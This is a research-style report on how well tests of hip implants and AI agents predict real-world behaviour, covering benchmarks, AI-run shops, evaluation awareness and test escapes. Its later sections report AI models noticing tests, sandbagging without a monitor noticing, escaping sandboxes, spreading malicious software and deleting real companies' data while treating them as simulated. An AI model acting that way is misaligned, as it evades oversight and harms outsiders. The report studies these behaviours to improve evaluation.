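Inquiries usually examine tests that predicted wrongly, so these cases can't show how often testing fails. Most hip and knee implants that pass their tests seem to do well. In *Are joint replacement registries cost-effective?*, Okafor, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) count 2,554 hip and knee devices registered in Australia between 2012 and 2025, and 70 recalls over the same period, or fewer than three per hundred. *What is happening with hip replacement?* reported in 2011 that 95% of people with a hip replacement still had a working joint ten years later.

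This is reassuring for patients, but the tests may have contributed little to it. If 97 of every 100 new implants are sound because they closely resemble older ones, a test that passes everything will be right 97% of the time. A low recall rate doesn't show how many of the other three the test stops, which is what matters for a licence. Some bad implants may also go unnoticed because only a few dozen patients have them. The Australian registry's 2010 report listed more than 1,500 combinations of hip stem and cup, but surgeons had used only 72 of them in more than 400 operations each.

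In Australian data, 10.9% of ASR resurfacing hips needed a revision within five years, compared with 4% of all other resurfacing hips, according to *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*. The general idea of a resurfacing hip was therefore workable.

Comparisons with hips removed from patients give better evidence that simulators can predict wear. Al-Hajjar and colleagues note that wear in the standard test agrees with wear in well-positioned metal hips. When the centres were out of line, simulators reproduced the rate and pattern of wear on ceramic hips, and the sizes of the particles. An earlier study of metal resurfacing hips found that the same condition raised wear fourteenfold, to rates like those on hips removed from patients. So simulators could predict both good and bad outcomes when they ran the right conditions. The mistake was applying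 a result from well-positioned hips to every patient.

Organisations can make the sample less biased by investigating failures that hurt nobody. NASA classed Starliner's 2019 flight as a "high visibility close call", a label it had used about 24 times since 2004. It gave the same label to a 2013 leak in an astronaut's spacesuit that could have suffocated him. The equivalent for surgical robots would be to investigate every time a surgeon had to stop the machine, even if the patient was unharmed.

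## How well do tests of AI agents predict their work in deployment?

Comparing test results with real use is less risky for an AI agent than for an artificial hip or a spacecraft, because a failed task usually means a wrong refund or some rejected code. Several teams made such comparisons in 2026. Their agents mostly did worse with real people than in the tests, though some test scores underestimated real performance.

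### What the tests replace

Most tests of agents are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run code and delete files without harming anyone. For tasks on the web, testers often build copies of websites. *WebForge* (2026) describes WebArena, a benchmark with four self-contained web applications, 812 tasks and programs that check the answers.

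The benchmark τ-bench tests customer service agents by having a second AI model play a customer who wants, for example, a return or a change of flight. The agent looks up and edits the company's records while following a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the expected one.

| Stand-in | What it replaces | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated computer | A company's machines, accounts and data | Colleagues who change the same files; lasting consequences |
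| Copied website | The live site | New content, outages, blocks on automated visitors |
| AI model playing a customer | A person | Vague requests, impatience, mistakes |
| Automatic grader | The person who relies on the work | Faults that the grader doesn't check for |

### Copied and live websites

Testers have good reasons to avoid the live web. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that web content changes, so a stored answer may become wrong, and that anti-bot measures such as CAPTCHAs interrupt the agent. *WebForge* cites a study in which 12% of a sample of tasks from real websites expired within a year. But a shopper's agent will face the same changes and CAPTCHAs, and a test on a copied site leaves them out.

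*WebChoreArena* (2025) gave three models tedious chores on copied sites and another 70 chores on live ones.

| Model | Success on copied sites | Success on live sites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

The two stronger models' success rates were about a third lower on the live sites. The live chores were different and may have been harder, which could explain some of the drop. A paired trial would have ruled this out. The three models, all now old, stayed in the same order, but chance could easily explain the gap between GPT-5, which completed 22 of the 70 live chores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 17. Only GPT-4o, which completed four, was clearly behind.

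Testers can add some of the missing real-world conditions to a simulated environment. *WAREX* (2025) adds realistic faults to existing benchmarks that assume perfect websites and a stable network, and reports that agents then did far worse. Unlike a real outage, an added fault can be repeated, but testers have to think of it first, as they do with simulated road hazards. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) treats controlled and live tests as complements that cannot replace each other.

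### Simulated and real customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people and 31 AI models in the role of the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks. GPT-5.2, the agent in the main comparison, succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, with a highest success rate of 77.8%.

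The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. One simulated customer, GPT-4o, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. A simulated customer may give a full name, email address, order number and date in its first message, whereas a person is more likely to write just that they need help with a return, so the agent has to ask for the rest.

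More capable models did not reliably imitate customers more realistically. Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave. In a small trial of 50 tasks, some features of its messages became more human, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The researchers recruited the participants online to play customers. The participants had no flight or money of their own at stake, so real customers may be even harder to serve.

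An agent's average success rate in simulation can be close to its average with people even when simulation underestimates its success on some tasks and overestimates it on others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar study with GPT-4o as the agent and people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria as the customers. They chose 18 retail tasks so that the agent's success rates with simulated customers were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%. But the agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks where it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on the tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

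Part of the first difference comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They rated each task on five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five about a third of the time. So some of the tasks that seemed impossible would have gone better on a rerun with the same simulator. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain this way. The simulated average over all the retail tasks was about 68%, so a rerun would more likely have raised the 60% than lowered it.

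Results also differed between groups of customers. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. A company whose customers differ from the simulated ones can't assume that a published score applies to its own.

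The choice of simulator also affects the score. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer, the same GPT-4o agent's success on the full set of retail tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A regulator who accepts such scores should specify the simulator in advance so that developers can't pick an easy one.

Neither study tested whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each compared people and simulators mainly with one agent. To test this, Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers compare many agents using simulated customers, have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking stays the same.

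### Automatic graders and human judges

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participants whether the agent had completed the task. The participants said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's program had marked as failures. They said it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those the program had marked as successes.

Combined with the 63.6% success rate, these figures imply that people counted about 68% of all the conversations as successes, close to the program's rate. Yet they disagreed with the program about nearly half of the conversations. The program's verdict on a conversation did not help predict the customer's (the correlation r was about zero), so a developer could not use the program's grades to reduce the number of people needed.

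The customers may have been wrong, because they couldn't see the database and a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's policy forbids. A company needs to know both whether the customer was satisfied and whether the records are correct before it lets an agent issue refunds alone.

On live websites, testers may have no database to check and sometimes use another AI model to judge the agent's work. *WebForge* cites a study in which GPT-4o's judgments agreed with people's only 68% of the time.

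Software is a better place to study automatic grading because open-source projects already have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems from such projects, with solutions graded automatically by running tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 proposed changes, or pull requests (PRs), by five models from 2024 and 2025. Most of the PRs had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

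METR measured that inconsistency by mixing in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers, who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change, accepted only 68% of the human ones. On average, the automatic score was 24 percentage points above the maintainers' acceptance rate after adjusting for this inconsistency, and 35 points above it before.

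Some of the rejections were for style problems, which take up a maintainer's time but harm nobody. In other cases the change failed to solve the problem or broke other code. A company that let the agent publish without review would pass those faults on to its users.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't produce acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise. The models are also older than those in use at the end of 2026, but maintainers' standards have remained hard to meet. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark from June 2026 that uses maintainers' criteria. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest tasks, though that score is weak evidence about routine work.

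Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. To look for this error in SWE-bench Verified, METR had maintainers review solutions that had failed the tests on 27 problems. The maintainers found an acceptable solution to only one of these problems, so the tests in this benchmark were far more often too lenient than too strict.

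A maintainer's approval is a stand-in for usefulness, which is hard to measure directly. An earlier METR trial found that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says newer data suggest a speed-up, but the trial method has become unreliable. Some developers declined to take part or held back some of their work, which probably made the measured speed-up too small.

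### A simulated shop and real ones

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, uses both a simulated shop and real ones. In its simulation, Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It manages stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the first version, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money, and that employees goaded it into selling goods well below cost. With the second version, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, loss-making weeks became rare, but the agent was still easy to fool. It was willing to fix a price for onions months ahead, a kind of contract that American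 law bans. It also announced an employee as the shop's new chief executive after a colleague made an unproven claim about a vote.

Besides using newer models, Anthropic gave the agent better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It counts these checks among the most effective changes. A simulator score for the model alone would not have predicted the improvement, so the evidence has to cover the whole system, as with the rabbit robot and its controller.

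Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said in June 2026 that the office vending machine now ran so well that humans could hardly do better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). His company has an interest in that view, but he was frank about the limits. When about 25 Fortune journalists sent another of its agents dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. τ-bench could not have revealed this problem because it gives the agent one customer at a time.

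Agents have done worse at running larger businesses. Andon Labs gave an agent running on Claude $100,000 for a store in San Francisco. By September 2026, after about five months, $60,000 was left, according to a newspaper report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The agent also lost track of its own rules. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts only after somebody reminded it of a policy it had written.

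An agent running on Gemini opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that the café took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent over $16,000, some of it on set-up. The agent arranged permits and hired staff competently, but on some days it ordered bread too late for the sandwiches. It also bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, according to Andon Labs, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*. In November the café still had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in, as Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*.

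Success in the simulated vending machine business was not good evidence that the agent could run a café, which also has a kitchen and staff. New cafés often lose money under human managers too, so without a similar café run by a person for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the losses were due to the agent.

In *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) reports that after GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini at the café, the team asked it to justify the opening hours. It replied that they were the best ones because the café had made no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. A simulator built from the café's sales records would have the same blind spot, because it would contain no early-morning customers for an agent to discover.

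Results from the real businesses can't yet confirm the simulator's ranking of models. Petersson reports that Claude Opus 4.7 came first in Vending-Bench, GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. The café appeared to do better under GPT-5.5 than under Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini had managed the opening, when newspaper coverage brought unusual demand. Each model ran the café once, under different conditions.

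Andon Labs' partial solution is to copy a real business at a chosen moment and continue it in simulation. At one of its AI-run radio stations, a listener had requested a song associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. The team copied the station's history up to a request of this kind and ran the simulation from there 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of its trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

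The method estimates a rate from one real incident, and the models start from a real history. Even so, 25 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 11%. The listeners are also simulated from the point where the history is copied, so the continuation becomes less realistic the longer it runs.

### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

OpenAI goes further in using real records. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) sets out the company's method in five steps:

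1. Sample recent conversations that people had with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for misbehaviour, including kinds that nobody has seen before.
4. Estimate how often each kind will occur after release.
5. After release, make the same measurements on real conversations and compare the results.

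The last step makes this method more useful to a regulator than most tests of AI models, because the developer commits to a number and later finds out whether it was right. The paper reports that in a study of GPT-5.4, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The estimated rates were less accurate. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically appear as 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly tenfold. A tenfold underestimate would make a model that misbehaves 100 times in 100,000 appear to do so only 10 times, which could change a decision to release it.

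A developer could also assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Where rates changed a lot, OpenAI's simulation was closer to the truth than this assumption in 8 of 11 cases. In all four cases compared, it also beat a set of prompts chosen to be challenging. If the simulation and the assumption were equally good, the simulation would still win at least 8 of 11 cases about 11% of the time. Counting only rates that changed also puts the assumption of no change at a disadvantage, and The Daily Pac reports that the results over all categories were more mixed.

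The automatic search may be more valuable than the rates. It would have caught a new problem in GPT-5.1, which used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. A test written in advance would probably not have checked for this.

The method has the same weakness as the recordings of surgeons that Yee and colleagues used to measure prediction error. Each conversation up to the cut came from the old model, so the new model never has to deal with the results of its own earlier mistakes. Those results may greatly affect how well an agent performs over an hour of work. OpenAI has extended the method to agents by simulating the tools they use, which makes longer tasks possible, but the simulated tools must also be validated.

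Outsiders also can't easily repeat the work, because users' conversations are private. OpenAI has asked whether public collections of conversations could be used instead. Until someone shows that they can, a regulator could require a developer to file its forecasts before release and have an auditor with access to the records check the forecasts afterwards.

### Rankings and consistency

No standard adjustment converts an agent's test score into its score under real conditions. Compared with their test scores, GPT-5 scored 17 points lower on live websites, GPT-5.2 scored up to 14 points lower with real customers, and coding agents scored 24 points lower when maintainers judged their work. On the hardest customer-service tasks, however, the simulated score was lower than the real one. A company would have to measure the difference for its own task.

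Rankings of models should be more dependable than their scores because, as with surgical simulators, an error that affects two models equally cancels out. But models can differ in a quality that the test doesn't measure. In METR's study, similar numbers of changes from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automatic tests (61, 60 and 63), but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse.

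A ranking is also of little use when the best models all score near the top, and a high average can hide inconsistency. Suppose a model answers 97% of a benchmark's questions correctly on a single try, but only 86% correctly on all five of five tries. Its failure rate rises from 3% to 14% when it has to be right every time.

If the model always failed the same 3% of questions, repeating them would not lower its score, so the drop must come from questions it gets right on some tries and wrong on others. Random errors could produce a drop of this size, since a model with a 97% chance of success on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time.

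The two patterns require different precautions, and a single average score doesn't show which one an agent needs. A company can catch many random errors by running a task twice and sending any disagreement to a person. Repetition won't catch the error when the agent always gets a task wrong in the same way, but the company can find such tasks in testing and exclude them from the licence.

A long task gives an agent more chances to fail than a single question does. The score on Vending-Bench 2 is an average over five runs, each lasting one simulated year. An agent that earned $10,000 in four runs but went bankrupt and earned nothing in the fifth would score the same as one that earned $8,000 every time. Five runs are also too few to find such a failure reliably. If an agent has a one in ten chance of going bankrupt in each run, there is a 59% chance that it won't go bankrupt in any of the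 five.

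## What if an AI agent can tell, or misjudges, whether it is being tested?

An AI agent runs on a language model, which can reason in words about its own situation. The agent may notice that a customer's messages read like a script, conclude that it is being tested, and act differently as a result. Researchers call an agent's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness." Nobody has reported similar reasoning in a surgical policy, such as reasoning about whether the tissue it is working on belongs to a patient.

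An agent's behaviour can depend on signs of a test even if the agent has no plan to deceive. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fragile models, whose habits happen to fit the wording of tests, from models that pursue different aims when they detect a test. The two look the same during the test, so a developer can't tell from good results alone which kind it has.

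Awareness can distort a result in either direction, and an agent can also be wrong about its situation.

| | It is a test | It is real |
|---|---|---|
| The agent treats it as a test | It may behave better for the graders, or worse because nothing is at stake | It may do real harm that it takes for part of an exercise |
| The agent treats it as real | The result is a fair guide, if the test has the right conditions | Ordinary use |

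### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each one, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the output would go to a user or to somebody scoring it. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The team calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

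The choice of questions and transcripts affects these scores. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08. Asking the question also suggests to the model that it might be in a test, so they treat the score as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. The score is an upper limit only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

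Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, and count how often it mentions a test. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such remarks in up to a third of the lab's tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal the developers did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counted them in simulated research work at an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often they appeared in replays of coding tasks that OpenAI staff had set.

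| Model | Setting | Runs that mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's tests for scheming | Up to a third |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | UK AISI's simulated AI company | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (preview), with reasoning | UK AISI's simulated AI company | 17.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replayed coding tasks | 9.6% |

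The settings differ too much for comparisons across the whole table, but newer models do not always mention being tested less often than older ones. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it significantly more than earlier models. In one case the rate was high enough to stop an assessment. Ivanov quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which says that Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but that the model said it was being tested so often that Apollo doubted its tests could provide much evidence.

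These counts are lower bounds, because a model can notice a test without writing that it has. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always put it into words. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitor noticing.

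A third approach examines a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open models 16 pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, they told the model it was talking to a real user, and in the other, an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the paired activations to get a direction from "test" to "real", then measured where other prompts fell along it. At the best layer of every model, these positions separated real chats from the questions of an honesty benchmark with a score above 0.7 on the same scale of 0.5 to 1. Benchmark questions also differ from chats in style, so the method may partly detect exam-like wording.

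At least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark gave no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did give a sign. The lack of any mention of a test in a model's written reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the model has not noticed one. Usually, only the developer can check a proprietary model's internal signals. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

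None of these measurements shows whether awareness of being tested changes how a model behaves. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about being tested, or the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

AI agents can sometimes tell when they are being tested. The Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, reports that when Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspicion of a test, the model's stated awareness of being tested fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%. Misaligned behaviour rose slightly, from 0% in the unaltered test to between 1% and 9%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also states that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

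Developers can reply that a model may notice a test and still behave as it would have anyway. OpenAI's replays offer some support for this. Over 54,218 coding tasks, a monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra was flagged 53% less often. Astra also said more often that it was being tested, which might have explained the difference. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed signs of knowing about the test, the difference grew slightly, to 57%. It should have shrunk if Astra had behaved well only because it was being tested.

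That comparison removes only the awareness that Astra put into words. The monitor also judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, so it will flag a model less often if that model writes down less incriminating material. The result counts against the simplest explanation of Astra's record but does not rule out others.

After its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would attack something outside its assignment. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also found much more reasoning about grading in this test than in its replays. Astra's reasoning about grading was largely about whether the task was impossible on purpose.

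UK AISI built a different test, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs (12%), which its perfect score on OpenAI's test had not predicted. When UK AISI explicitly said that the internet was out of bounds, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI could not yet say how much this had influenced Astra's actions.

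### Making tests harder to recognise

Souly and colleagues at UK AISI tried to build tests that models could not recognise, starting from Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays the user and supplies the results of the tested model's actions. Petri's scenarios often had suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. The team therefore copied the tools and request patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and compared the resulting tests with records of colleagues using it for real work.

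Improving the simulated surroundings worked well on ordinary coding tasks. Given a real transcript and a simulated one, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated one, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the models could still recognise the most important tests, those that gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, because the improved surroundings could not hide an unusual request.

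Souly and colleagues point out that a model's suspicion that it is being tested may be unavoidable, since testers care about high-stakes situations that models rarely meet. If a real request of the same kind would make the model equally suspicious, its behaviour in the test is still a reasonable guide to its behaviour in use. None of the four models tested sabotaged the research, but Souly and colleagues caution that a model might do so only when highly confident that nobody would catch it.

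OpenAI's replays combine real requests with simulated tools. OpenAI had a judge model compare each original run with its replay and pick the real one. The judge picked Astra's replay as the real run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart.

Greater realism has a drawback. Developers also train models largely in simulations, and the more convincing these become, the more reason a model has to treat a realistic detail as part of the exercise. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain.

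### Four exercises that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that the review had found three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, which led it to search about 481 million transcripts. On 9 September, it disclosed the fourth case and reported that the wider search had found no others as serious.

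All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. In each, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems were off limits.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it described the real systems |
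|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a way onto the internet | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | A replica, until it recognised the company |
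| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | It made its own target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

Meta and Google had similar incidents. Both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and The Indian Express in September 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, from UK AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

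### Mistaken belief or recklessness

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed their instructions. By September, it had concluded instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way about the evidence and pursued the task recklessly. It also said it had inferred too much about Claude's beliefs from what Claude wrote. Anthropic is judging its own models here, but METR has agreed to investigate independently.

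The strongest evidence of bias concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately and asked whether it came from a real system. They answered yes for 79% of the pieces. During the incident, the model clearly called incoming evidence real after only 1% of its actions and described it as part of a simulation after 72%. Nobody asked the model this question during the incident, which may explain part of the gap between 79% and 1%, but its frequent references to a simulation show that it had not simply ignored the question.

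Anthropic then restarted the incidents from chosen points with altered evidence, and the three models it studied in depth responded differently.

- **Mythos 5** responded to signs of reality in its words more than in its actions. At the point where it committed to publishing the malicious software, such signs raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. An unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.
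- **Opus 4.7** responded to permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered runs and 67% of those with added proof that the company was real. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the user cut it to zero.
- **The research model** responded to its belief about reality. Restarted from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped again in only 5.5% of runs. When Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, it always stopped. With a statement that the target was simulated, it never did.

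Awareness of being tested doesn't always change a model's behaviour, but a developer who uses this to defend test results would have to show that it holds for the particular model and task. Mythos 5's behaviour didn't change, but this isn't very reassuring because it remained harmful.

Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The program running the test was also meant to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates do not predict how often the models will misbehave in use.

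Whoever grants a licence should count a harmful action as a failure even if the agent correctly believed nothing was real, unless the developer can show that the agent reliably distinguishes simulations from the real world. In the incidents, two of the models also concluded that nothing was real when they were on the live internet.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty.

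### Counting recognised tests

A clean record supports less when the agent may have recognised the tests. In the worst case, an agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test and shows its usual behaviour only when it does not. If it recognises a share a of n runs, only (1 − a)n of them provide evidence about real use. The 95% upper limit on its failure rate after a clean record then rises from about 3/n to about

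3 / [(1 − a)n].

If an agent completes 1,000 clean runs but recognises 90% of them as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the runs set no limit, however many the developer adds.

Choosing a is difficult. The rate at which the agent mentions a test is too low, because the agent sometimes recognizes a test without saying so. Asking the agent directly may give too high a figure, because the question itself prompts suspicion. A developer can avoid choosing a by showing that the agent acts the same way when testers change the signs of a test, as Anthropic did in its restarted runs. For an agent that pays invoices, testers could run the same suspicious invoice with signs that point to a live account, with signs that point to a test, and with no signs at all. If the payments differ, the developer needs to apply the correction to the clean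 record.

### Keeping the test itself safe

A surgeon practising on a phantom cannot injure a patient, but an AI agent in a simulated environment can harm people outside it if the boundary fails, and those people have not agreed to take part. Nobody had reviewed the risk to the companies whose systems Claude entered, the way an ethics board would for patients in a trial. Chan (2026) reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three companies in the first disclosure had not noticed the intrusion.

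Testers therefore have to verify isolation themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, and Anthropic says neither knew the connection was open. It ran through machines the model reached during the exercise, so checking only the computer the model started on could have missed the fault. Anthropic concludes that someone should have checked every route to the internet beforehand and watched the logs during the runs, which lasted 10 to 34 hours.

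Such a check would probably not have stopped OpenAI's models, which used a flaw that nobody knew about. As agents get better at breaking into systems, testers need a monitor that can detect an escape and halt the run. It also has to judge the agent's actions without accepting the agent's explanation of them. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

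Testers should also give the agent a way to stop. The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its impossible task before its run ended, but the command failed each time. When Anthropic replayed the research model's incident and told the model it could end a broken exercise without penalty, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone in every replay.

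## What does supervised use show about unsupervised use?

Before letting a system act alone, a developer can try it on real cases while a person stays in charge. In shadow mode, the system receives live cases and someone records its outputs, but nobody acts on them. Hospitals call this a silent trial. In supervised action, the system does the work while a person approves its steps or stands ready to take over.

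Shadow mode shows how a system handles real inputs without putting anyone at risk. Supervised action also shows the consequences of the system's actions, but the results depend on both the system's performance and the supervisor's.

### Silent trials in hospitals

A silent trial, which runs a model on new patients without showing clinicians its predictions, can stop a bad deployment. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have a blockage that needs surgery. On images held back from the original data, it scored 0.90 out of 1, where guessing gives 0.5. In a silent trial lasting about four months, its score fell to 0.50 because it labelled all 523 kidneys as blocked.

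The researchers first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right. Adjusting for age and side hardly helped. The main cause was the file format, because the model had learned from JPEG images and the new ones were PNGs. Converting them raised the score to 0.85, and after retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. Testing on the original files could not have revealed the fault, no matter how many images were included.

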